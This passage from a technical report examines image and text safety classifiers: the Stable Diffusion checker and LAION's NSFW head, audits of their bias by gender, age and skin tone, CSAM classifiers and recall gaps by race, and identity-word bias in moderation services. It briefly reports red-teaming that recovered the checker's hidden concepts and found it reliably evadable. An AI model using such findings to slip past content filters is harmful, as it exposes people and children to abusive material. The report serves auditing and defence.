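If the other 14 scores are lower still, the checker passes the first photograph and blocks the second, although the adult looks the same in both. The developers probably accepted more false alarms to catch sexual images of children because these are much worse than other sexual images. They wrote this interaction between two concepts into the code, but a trained head can also learn one from its data without anyone intending it.

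### What the checker covers

Stability AI published the concept vectors but not the words behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) embedded long lists of candidate words with the same text encoder, compared the results with the stored vectors, and found exact matches for 15 of the 17. For one of the others, their best guess was "naked person", with a similarity of 0.93. They later learned of a list in a repository belonging to LAION, the dataset organisation, which showed that the original phrase was about a child. An auditor who interprets a vector by finding the nearest phrase can therefore get a very close match and still miss the most important word.

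All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex. In tests by Rando and colleagues, the checker blocked no violence or gore, including violent images of children. The special care rule does not help with those images, because it only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts. The gap probably comes from the developers' choice of concepts rather than from the encoder. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used Q16, another classifier on CLIP embeddings, to tag images of weapons, violence and murder, so the embeddings carry at least some of the necessary information. Rando and colleagues also found that users could reliably evade the checker even for sexual content.

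A company building on Stable Diffusion in 2022 would have struggled to discover any of this. The checker had no model card, the standard document describing a model's purpose and limits, and no documentation of the special care rule. Rando and colleagues had to identify the version of CLIP from code changes that the developers had proposed but not yet merged. The developers said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit material. The researchers accept this concern as valid but argue that secrecy did more harm, because it kept other developers from seeing that they needed a separate filter for violence. Even the researchers' pseudocode has the special care adjustment backwards, though their main text describes it correctly.

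CompVis later published *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, but it answers few of these questions. Its fields for training data, test data and results all read "More information needed".

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". The researchers attribute this to CLIP placing pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw". That is plausible, although the generator may also have drawn him differently. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) used other classifiers to evaluate generated images, citing the checker's high false positive rate.

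According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*, the company's software for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, does not include the safety checker, though developers can add it themselves.

### LAION's trained head

LAION, a non-profit organisation, published LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of this dataset. LAION gave each image an NSFW score between 0 and 1, using a head it had trained on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings. The safety checker uses the same version of CLIP.

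NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* documents a tool that reuses this head and lists the head's layers. They convert the 768 numbers of the embedding to 64, then 512, then 256 and finally one score, using about 214,000 weights. Like LionGuard 2's network, this one discards most of its input, because changes to the embedding along at least 704 independent directions cannot affect the score.

According to Schuhmann and colleagues, LAION collected labelled images by searching an earlier dataset for images whose CLIP embeddings lay close to keywords for five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" (sexual anime) and "sexy". Images added from two art collections brought the total to about 682,000. LAION treated the first two categories as safe and the other three as NSFW. CLIP therefore supplied the head's input embeddings and also selected most of its labelled examples. If CLIP places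 an ordinary portrait of a woman near "sexy", the portrait can enter the training set as an NSFW example, and the head then learns CLIP's mistake as a correct label.

It is unclear exactly which of these images LAION used to train the released head. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) puts its training set at about 242,000 images. A copy of the training script, Hugging Face's *nsfw clip*, shows only that LAION reduced the labels to NSFW or not, used an automated search to choose the network, and set aside a tenth of the data for validation.

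The test results in the LAION-5B paper are for a different classifier, so they do not measure how good the CLIP head is. LAION first trained an EfficientNet, an image network that does not use CLIP, and later switched to the CLIP head. On 5,000 hand-checked images, the EfficientNet caught 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones.

### An audit of false alarms

Leu and colleagues at Osaka University tested both CLIP filters in a paper for FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They also tested NSFW-CNN, an image network trained end to end without CLIP. They set a threshold of 0.7 for the two classifiers that give scores and kept the Stable Diffusion checker's built-in thresholds.

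The test images came from two collections in which annotators had recorded people's appearance. The researchers used 4,037 images showing only women and 7,069 showing only men from GCC (Google Conceptual Captions), a collection of pictures gathered automatically from the web. They also used 3,611 images of women and 8,017 of men from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They treated every image as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates in per cent.

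| Images | LAION's head | Stable Diffusion checker | NSFW-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC, women | 18.5 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| GCC, men | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| MSCOCO, women | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| MSCOCO, men | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| GCC, lighter skin | 8.4 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| GCC, darker skin | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| GCC, aged 0–14 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| GCC, aged 15–29 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| GCC, aged 30–64 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
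| GCC, aged 65 or over | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

LAION's classifier head flagged nearly one in five of the GCC images of women, a rate 17.9 percentage points higher than for men. Most of the flagged pictures of women that the researchers inspected showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of those had feminine or gender-nonconforming features. The paper reports 834 flagged images in total, somewhat more than its rates for men and women imply, but even if all the extra images showed men, the rate for men would be only about 1.2%.

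Some of those flags may reflect a disagreement about policy. Leu and colleagues mention that a few of the images have a more sexual tone, and GCC was collected automatically and less selectively than MSCOCO. LAION trained the head to treat "sexy" pictures as NSFW, so flagging these images would be consistent with its labels. A policy disagreement is less likely to explain the MSCOCO results, where the head still flagged women more than six times as often as men.

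All three classifiers flagged images of people with lighter skin more often than images of people with darker skin. This evidence is weaker, because only 1,048 GCC images showed people with darker skin and LAION's head flagged about 20 of them. The audit also compares one attribute at a time, so if women make up a larger share of the lighter-skinned group, gender could explain part of the skin-tone gap.

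According to the paper's table, the Stable Diffusion checker flagged children most often and LAION's head flagged people aged 15 to 29 most often, but the paper's text reverses the two. The table fits the checker's design better, since the special care rule lowers the thresholds for pictures that match a child concept. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes. Running the checker without the special care rule would show how many of these false alarms the rule causes.

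The researchers hid random regions of each image and recorded how the classifier's output changed, to find out which parts mattered. Faces, especially women's, mattered most to LAION's head. In one picture, a woman's face influenced the score more than the much less clothed man beside her. Food often mattered to the Stable Diffusion checker, including sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. Leu and colleagues wrote that nobody had revealed the checker's 17 concepts and guessed that some might describe similar shapes. But Rando and colleagues had published a list of the concepts two years earlier, and it supports this guess because it includes words for genitals.

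Leu and colleagues did not measure recall, citing a lack of reliable NSFW test sets and the ethical problems of downloading and keeping such images. Their audit therefore can't show which filter is better overall. The checker has a smaller gender gap, but how many sexual images it misses is unknown.

### Separating the encoder from the labels and thresholds

Both CLIP filters use the same frozen encoder, but the gap between women's and men's false positive rates on GCC is 17.9 points for LAION's head and 1.4 points for the checker, so the encoder alone cannot explain the difference. A different threshold cannot explain it either. Changing the threshold on LAION's head can't move the two rates in opposite directions, but matching the checker's rates would require the women's rate to fall from 18.5% to 5.5% while the men's rose from 0.7% to 4.1%. The two heads must therefore rank the images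 differently, which suggests that LAION's larger gap comes from what its head learned from its labels.

NSFW-CNN, which does not use CLIP, flagged women in GCC about six times as often as men, which is further evidence that training data matter. Collections of online pornography may contain many more women than men. If so, a classifier can lower its training error by treating a woman's face as a sign of pornography. This is a guess, because neither training set comes with counts by gender. The definition of NSFW also matters. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of scoring models for image generators, warns that NSFW classifiers encode subjective judgements and may flag some identities or bodies disproportionately.

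The encoder makes gender easy for a classifier head to use. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a single-layer classifier on CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs identified gender with an F1 of about 0.99. If gender correlates with the NSFW label in the training data, even a small head can learn the correlation.

CLIP's associations also affect a filter even when no head is trained, as the Trump pictures suggest. Biometric Update's *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model* reports an early audit in which researchers classified 10,000 face photographs by comparing them with category names. CLIP assigned 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women to categories related to crime. In the NSFW audit, women had the higher error rate, so it makes little sense to describe CLIP as biased against one gender in general. CLIP's developers, quoted in the safety checker's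 model card, found that such disparities could shift depending on how they constructed the categories. A different choice of 17 phrases for the safety checker could therefore produce different gaps between groups, even with the same encoder.

Some measurements of CLIP's bias also need a baseline. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises an experiment in which about 6.4 of every 10 MSCOCO images returned for gender-neutral queries showed men. But in the part of MSCOCO that Leu and colleagues used, 69% of the images showed men. If the searched images had a similar balance, a search that ignored gender would also return mostly men.

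Removing the bias from the encoder looks difficult. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examined the version of CLIP that both filters use, on the task of sorting photographs of people into 42 professions. The study measured gender bias with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Switching off four attention heads in the last layers lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly improved accuracy, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not have this effect. The four heads do carry some gender bias, but about 95% of the measured association remained without them. Age bias was even more diffuse. The study did not test an NSFW filter, so even this small improvement might not carry over to one.

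Changing the labels may be more promising. One test would be to keep CLIP frozen and retrain LAION's head on human-labelled images, with as many safe pictures of women as of men. If the gender gap closed without a loss of recall, the labels were the main problem. If the gap remained, the embeddings probably place safe and sexual pictures of women too close together for a head of that size to separate.

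### What filtering does to a dataset

A filter with unequal error rates changes the balance of the data it keeps. Leu and colleagues argue that NSFW filters can make women scarcer in image datasets that already contain more men, but they do not measure the change, which can be estimated from their figures. The GCC test images include 1.75 images of men for every image of women. Removing everything that LAION's head flags would raise this ratio to about 2.1, while the Stable Diffusion checker would barely change it (1.78). In MSCOCO, LAION's head would raise the ratio from 2.22 to 2.32. These estimates cover only wrongly removed images. A real dataset would also lose its sexual images. If most of those show women, the ratio would rise further, and even a perfect filter would raise it.

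LAION used the head to tag about 3% of LAION-5B, or roughly 175 million images, as NSFW, and left users of the dataset to decide whether to remove them. When Schuhmann and colleagues used LAION-5B to fine-tune GLIDE, an image generator from OpenAI, they excluded images tagged as NSFW or likely to be. NVIDIA's data preparation software still includes the head for this purpose, with a default threshold of 0.5 according to its *NSFW Filter* documentation. Anyone who keeps that default removes images that score between 0.5 and 0.7 as well as those flagged at the audit's threshold of 0.7, so the audit's false positive rates are probably lower than the rates in this use.

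Biased filters can also mislead researchers who use them for measurement. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applied an off-the-shelf NSFW detector to generated pictures to compare how often the generator sexualised people of different genders and races. If the detector flags safe pictures of women more often than safe pictures of men, as all three audited classifiers did on GCC, some of the measured difference comes from the detector. Researchers can correct for this by first measuring the detector's false positive rate for each group on pictures that people have confirmed are safe.

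An image filter also misses harm in the captions. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) compared LAION's NSFW scores with the output of a classifier for hateful, targeted and aggressive text. Removing images with high NSFW scores did not remove all the hateful and targeted captions, so the researchers recommend filtering both images and captions. LAION's head could not have detected the harm in those captions, because its only input is the image embedding.

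Before anyone applied the NSFW tags, LAION had used a smaller version of CLIP to discard nearly 90% of an initial collection of about 50 billion image–text pairs. The filter removed English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. LAION wanted to remove pairs whose captions did not match their images, but Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that this selection passes on CLIP's flaws and biases. It also removed accurately captioned pairs if CLIP scored them too low, and people who study the published dataset cannot count those losses because the discarded pairs are not in it.

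Despite this screening, investigators found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, and LAION withdrew the dataset. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which LAION released in 2024 after removing 2,236 links. LAION identified those links by comparing the dataset with more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known illegal images and web addresses, rather than using a classifier.

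## Classifiers for child sexual abuse images

Leu and colleagues did not measure recall in their audit of NSFW filters, partly because keeping sexual images raises ethical problems. The law is a further obstacle for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to possess in most countries. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law also forbids developers to use such material, even simulated, to stress-test their AI models. An outside auditor therefore can't collect the unsafe half of a test set. To measure recall, she needs help from one of the few organizations allowed to hold the images. In the United States, the main one is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that receives companies' reports of suspected abuse through its CyberTipline.

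### Known images and new ones

Platforms look for these images in two ways. Hash matching computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with the fingerprints of images that specialists have already verified. A match is strong evidence, and the platform needs to store only the fingerprints. Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has verified yet, but a classifier can, because it estimates from the image itself how likely it is to show abuse. A classifier makes more mistakes than hash matching, so trained people have to review what it flags. ROOST, which makes free safety software including the review tool Coop, reports in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that classifiers have become more important as offenders create new material, some of it with AI.

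When a classifier flags a new image and a reviewer confirms it, the image's fingerprint can go on the list, and hash matching can then catch later copies. The classifier is meant to find images that hash matching misses, so an auditor learns little about how much it adds by measuring its recall on images already on the lists.

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of building these classifiers. Some developers train directly on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids training on illegal material. The Stable Diffusion checker's special care rule combined similar cues. François and colleagues argue that direct training detects a broader range of abuse. They count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material and say that buyers usually can't find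 out which method a vendor uses, let alone how its accuracy varies between groups of children.

### Why Thorn and Hive classify embeddings

The child safety organisation Thorn and the AI company Hive released one of these classifiers in November 2024. They trained it partly on CyberTipline data, according to Kowatek's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024). Hive's documentation, *CSAM Detection*, says that the service computes embeddings of the customer's image or video, permanently deletes the original, and then runs the classifier on the embeddings alone. It does this to avoid storing any abuse material. Hive is now replacing this service with one that combines the classifier with hash matching.

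Once the original is deleted, Hive cannot look at the picture if a customer disputes a score, or find out whether another encoder would have represented it better. The customer has to review the original upload. Embeddings also need protection, because they carry a good deal of information about the image. The documentation does not specify how long Hive keeps them.

The same separation could make restricted data easier to use. If the encoder is frozen, a body such as NCMEC could run it on its own premises and give a developer only the embeddings and labels. The developer could then train and test heads without holding any images. Hive does not say that it trained its classifier this way. The legal status of the embeddings would need settling first, and the developer couldn't inspect the images behind the errors or fine-tune the encoder if it separated the images poorly.

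### OpenAI's classifier and model card

OpenAI released its own classifier on 16 November 2026 and offers it free to organisations it has vetted. The classifier gives a main score and a separate signal that an abuse image may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published a model card covering the classifier's architecture, data, training, evaluation and known limitations. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The card reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and by age, race and sex. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

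It is unclear from Newsroom America's account whether the classifier uses a frozen encoder. A developer with access to confirmed abuse images could instead fine-tune the whole network, so the results below are not evidence about frozen encoders. The card is useful as a standard of disclosure that builders of frozen-encoder filters could also meet.

### What 48% fewer flags means

OpenAI's offline evaluation used labelled images that the classifier had not trained on, so it could measure recall. Its online evaluation used images that people had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer of these uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

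The last figure follows from the other two. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 showed abuse. The new one flags 520 and still finds 200, so precision rises from 20% to 38%, a factor of 1/0.52 = 1.92. False flags fall from 800 to 320, a drop of 60%. The 200 is hypothetical, but the factor of 1.92 is the same for any starting precision.

This helps reviewers, who see fewer harmless private pictures and can spend more time on actual abuse. But it isn't evidence that the classifier misses fewer abuse images. Both tools could miss the same large number of images, or find equal numbers of different ones. To estimate the misses, OpenAI would have to review a random sample of uploads that neither tool flagged. If one in 100,000 of those uploads showed abuse, a reviewer would have to look at about 100,000 private images to find a single miss.

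Newsroom America does not name the existing tool. It may be Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was using on uploads in September 2025, but the announcement should not count as a direct test of the two products.

The card also warns that precision on a labelled test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. Suppose one upload in 10,000 shows abuse and the classifier's recall is 85%. For half of its flags to be correct, it can wrongly flag only about one safe image in 12,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an auditor would need to run about 36,000 safe images through the classifier without a false flag. She could do this part of the audit legally because it requires only safe images, but OpenAI would have to approve her access.

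Three companies tested the classifier before its release and reported different things:

- fal, which hosts AI image generators, said its reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is close to a precision figure, but some of the other 28% may have been abuse images that were already known.
- invideo AI, a video-making service, said that one flagged case in four led to a ban. That depends on its rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.
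- SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, said the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, for one kind of material.

None of these figures can confirm the others, because each measures something different.

### Recall by race

The card's most serious result is in its demographic evaluation. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights this gap. The table converts these rates into images missed.

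| Abuse images tagged as | Recall | Flagged per 1,000 | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 61.3% | 613 | 387 |
| Other group with the lowest recall | 84.5% | 845 | 155 |
| Other group with the highest recall | 90.3% | 903 | 97 |

The classifier misses 2.5 to 4 times as many images tagged as Black as images from the other groups. These are counts of images, not children, and one child may appear in many images. These misses are more serious than the false positives that Leu and colleagues measured, because a miss can leave a child's abuse undetected.

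### What could explain the gap

A difference in recall between groups could come from the test set, the labels, the threshold, the training data or the encoder, and each cause needs a different fix. Measuring recall by group is not enough to identify the cause.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless the group was very small or its images were very alike. With only 100 independent images tagged as Black, the 95% confidence interval around 61.3% would run from about 52% to 71%, well below the other groups. But images from one case often resemble each other, so the classifier may get them all right or all wrong. If those 100 images came from ten cases, the interval could run from roughly 30% to 90%. An auditor should therefore ask how many separate cases each group contains, as well as how many images.

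The groups may also contain different kinds of images. Recall is lower for the youngest children, so a group with a larger share of them would score worse even if race had no effect. But age alone could explain the gap only if the groups differed greatly in age. If recall were 50% for the youngest children and 90% for everyone else (invented figures), the youngest would have to make up 72% of the images tagged as Black to produce a recall of 61.3%, but only 14% of a group with a recall of 84.5%. Results broken down by both race and age would show how much of the gap age explains.

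Label errors could affect the result in two ways. In the training data, annotators may have wrongly marked more images of Black children as safe, perhaps because they overestimated the children's ages. The classifier would then learn to score similar images too low. In the test data, annotators may have wrongly marked more lawful images in this group as abuse, so some of the classifier's apparent misses would be correct. NCMEC's specialists could check for both errors by relabelling a sample without seeing the original labels or the classifier's scores.

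The racial tags are also a problem because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. One category can include a wide range of skin tones, so the result does not show whether skin tone, lighting or something else lowers the scores.

A single threshold can turn a difference in scores into a large difference in recall. Suppose the scores of abuse images follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group. The 61.3% recall for images tagged as Black would then put the threshold 0.29 standard deviations below their average score, while recall of 84.5% and 90.3% in other groups would put it 1.02 and 1.30 standard deviations below theirs. Abuse images tagged as Black would therefore score about 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations lower on average than those of other groups. Lowering the threshold enough to raise their recall to 84.5% would raise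 recall for the other groups to between 96% and 98%. This would shrink the gap by about half, but reviewers would get many more false flags.

The scores of safe images would help distinguish a uniform shift in scores from a loss of information. If safe pictures of Black children also score lower, the classifier may still rank images within the group as well as it does elsewhere, with an equal AUC. If only the abuse images score lower, the classifier separates safe from unsafe images less well for this group, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The NSFW audit gives a weak reason to suspect a shift, because all three of its classifiers flagged safe pictures of darker-skinned people less often. But correcting a shift with a separate threshold for each group would require the platform to infer the race of everyone in an uploaded picture.

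To tell whether the training data or the encoder causes the gap, OpenAI would need a retraining test like the one suggested for LAION's head. If its classifier has a separate encoder, OpenAI could keep that encoder fixed and train a new head with more images tagged as Black, or with more weight on those images. Even if the gap remained, the encoder might not be the cause, because too few varied examples could produce the same result. Outsiders can't run this test without the restricted images.

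More examples may be hard to get, because OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data. ROOST notes that a small group of companies makes most reports to child safety hotlines, and that the hotlines' figures reflect how much abuse is detected and reported rather than how much occurs. If the tools those companies use already miss more images of Black children, fewer such images reach NCMEC, and the next classifier has fewer to learn from. The test set would also contain too few of the images that existing tools miss, so true recall could be lower than 61.3%.

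### Checking the results without the images

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the disparity and say it should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They don't conclude that its classifier is worse than others, because no competitor has published comparable figures. They expect other CSAM classifiers to have similar gaps, given earlier evidence of demographic gaps in text moderation and image filtering. Their assessment clearly criticizes the racial gap, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but it isn't fully independent, since one co-author, Camille François, is president of ROOST, which connected the classifier to Coop at its launch.

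Developers report their own tests in model cards, and almost nobody else is allowed to repeat tests that use child sexual abuse images. François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers. A trusted body such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation would keep a test set of verified images, developers would submit their classifiers, and the server would return results by type of content, demographic group and origin. OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

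Such a server would need some safeguards. The trusted body should run the classifier itself, because Goyal and colleagues showed that an auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers may not notice when an operator substitutes false ones. If the body also supplies training data, it has to keep images from the same cases out of the test set. It should limit how often developers can submit, or they could tune their classifiers to the test. Even with these safeguards, the test set would still reflect which abuse cases people have already found.

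Some developers worry that publishing a classifier's weaknesses helps offenders. François and colleagues reply that secrecy is a poor defence on its own and that platforms should combine several safeguards. This is a convincing argument for publishing summary figures such as recall by group, which help a safety team decide where to add human review but give an offender little to act on. The argument is weaker for publishing the weights, because anyone who has them can privately test as many images as they like. GovTech could reasonably publish LionGuard 2's weights, but for a CSAM classifier, it is safer to publish a detailed card and have a trusted body run tests.

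## Identity words and bias in text classifiers

An auditor can test a text classifier for bias by changing only the group that a sentence names and comparing the two scores. Researchers call this a counterfactual test, because it estimates what the classifier would have done if the sentence had been about someone else. The comparison is cleaner than in audits of image filters, where auditors have to compare photographs of different people and a gap between groups may come from clothing, lighting or the kind of scene.

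### Swapping one word

Let s(A) be a sentence that names a baseline group, usually the socially dominant one, and s(B) the same sentence about another group. The gap is

gap = p(s(A)) − p(s(B)),

where p is the classifier's score. A negative gap means that the sentence scores as more harmful when it names group B. The auditor averages the gap over many sentences. The scores below are invented.

| Sentence | "straight" | "gay" | Gap |
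|---|---|---|---|
| My neighbour is ___. | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| The ___ couple next door moved out. | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| I can't stand ___ people. | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.08 |

The average gap is −0.13. In all three rows, the swap adds 1.5 to the total before the sigmoid. The gap is largest for the sentence with a middling score because the sigmoid flattens near 0 and 1. Whether the gap affects users depends on the threshold. At 0.5 no verdict changes, while at 0.25 the system blocks the first sentence only when the neighbour is gay.

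The test works only if both versions of a sentence deserve the same label. Some swaps change the correct label, because a remark that is harmless about one group can repeat a stereotype about another. Short, plain sentences are the least likely to have this problem.

### Five services, five million queries

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, ran this test on five commercial moderation services as part of an audit of over five million queries, made between March and August 2024. They built 34 pairs of neutral identity terms and inserted them into 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Most minority terms scored higher than their baselines, and terms for LGBTQIA+ people did so on every service. The word mattered as much as the group. "Gay" had an average gap of −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for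 Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white". Amazon's service had the largest gaps overall, for Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's had the smallest. (A description attached to the paper's chart reverses the meaning of the sign, but the definition in the text settles it.)

The researchers also measured ordinary errors on four labelled datasets. The pattern is clearest in ToxiGen, which contains mostly implicit hate (hate that avoids slurs), and HateXplain, which contains short, explicit posts. The figures are percentages.

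| Service | ToxiGen, hate missed | ToxiGen, safe flagged | HateXplain, hate missed | HateXplain, safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9 | 7.2 | 20.0 | 44.2 |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 76.8 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9 | 16.4 | 10.3 | 61.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 41.1 |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google) | 75.4 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 42.3 |

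OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate is probably wrong. Half the dataset is hateful, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful sentences. Perspective's 75.4% miss rate is partly due to its threshold. Its AUC on the same sentences was 0.83 and it wrongly flagged almost nothing, so a lower threshold would have caught much more.

To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that masks words in different combinations and estimates how much each contributes to the score. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed heavily to false positives, and cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" to missed hate. The researchers conclude that the services rely disproportionately on identity terms. This seems right about the errors but too strong as a general description of how the services decide, because they ran SHAP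 only on misclassified sentences. ToxiGen's harmless sentences are also about minority groups, and four of the five services left at least 83% of them unflagged. An identity word apparently raises the score, but usually not enough to trigger a flag.

Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the service. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% to 27% of the false positives, and counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred and often quote it) made up 6% to 9%. These shares show that the services flag counter-speech, but to learn how often, an auditor would also have to count the counter-speech that the services let through.

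### Flag rates and paraphrases

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited OpenAI's, Perspective's and Google's services and a fourth from the company Clarifai. Their main fairness measure, demographic parity, compares how often a service flags comments about two groups:

parity gap = |P(flagged | minority) − P(flagged | majority)|.

For OpenAI's service, the gap was 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. The disability figure compares physical disability with other disabilities, so it doesn't measure how the service treats disabled people in general.

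Unlike the counterfactual test, this measure compares different comments for each group. If 10% of the comments about heterosexual people and 23.2% of those about other orientations were abusive, a perfect filter would also have a gap of 0.132. Achara and Chhabra partly address this with a second measure, conditional statistical parity, which compares only comments that are negative about the group. But they selected those comments with another classifier, which may have its own biases.

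The two audits rank the services almost in reverse. Hartmann and colleagues found OpenAI's service the least biased, while Achara and Chhabra found it the least fair and Google's the fairest. The rankings probably differ because the audits used different measures. Google's service flagged far more comments than the others in both audits, and a filter that flags nearly everything flags every group at nearly the same rate. Achara and Chhabra's reference point for fairness is a program that flags comments at random. Parity in flagging rates is therefore a poor guide unless the auditor also reports error rates.

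To test robustness, they checked whether rewording a comment changed the verdict. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each comment and, in a milder version, translated one sentence into German and back. The robustness error is the absolute change in the share of comments flagged. For OpenAI's service, it was about 5 to 6 percentage points after back-translation and 20 to 32 after rewriting. This measure understates the instability because newly flagged comments cancel out those that are no longer flagged.

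After GPT-3.5 rewrote political comments from Reddit, OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of those it had flagged before. Some of the drop is correct, since GPT-3.5 sometimes removed the insult, as when it turned "NASTY WOMAN" into "fierce woman". But when Achara and Chhabra checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand, the rewrite had made only 16 of them harmless, far too few to explain the loss of 65%.

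### Why queries cannot locate the bias

If one of these services used a linear head on a frozen encoder, swapping "straight" for "gay" would change the logit by w·u, where w is the head's weight vector and u is the shift in the embedding. The encoder determines u and the head's training determines w, but an auditor who sees only scores can measure only their product. A large change could mean that the encoder places "gay" close to abusive text, or that the training labels led the head to give that direction too much weight.

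Most of the audited companies don't disclose enough to show whether their classifiers use frozen encoders. Amazon says its models are based on multilingual BERT. Achara and Chhabra describe Perspective and Clarifai as BERT-based too, and Google's service as built on its PaLM 2 model, but none of this shows whether the developers froze those models. OpenAI is the exception, at least for an early version of its filter, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They fine-tuned a GPT model, so any bias in that filter did not come from a frozen encoder alone.

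Training data can produce the same bias even if the encoder does not contribute to it. An early version of OpenAI's filter treated the phrase "all immigrants." on its own as hateful, and Markov and colleagues found that 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. In HateXplain, annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing the audit's neutral minority terms as hate speech. A head trained on such data can learn to treat a group's name as evidence of hate speech.

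### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Researchers who control both the model and the data can go further and build a worst case. Marks and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* using Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then tested the probe on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

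The probe had mostly learned to predict gender. It identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, but its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 24.4%.

Their remedy, SHIFT, needs no gender labels and no balanced training data:

1. Use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the model's activations as sums of mostly interpretable features, to find the features that most affect the probe's output.
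2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data with those features still removed.

The researchers found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, for example because they promoted words associated with women.

| Probe on Pythia-70M | Profession | Match with gender | Worst group |
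|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on biased data works here because, once the gender features are gone, profession is the main thing left that separates the two classes.

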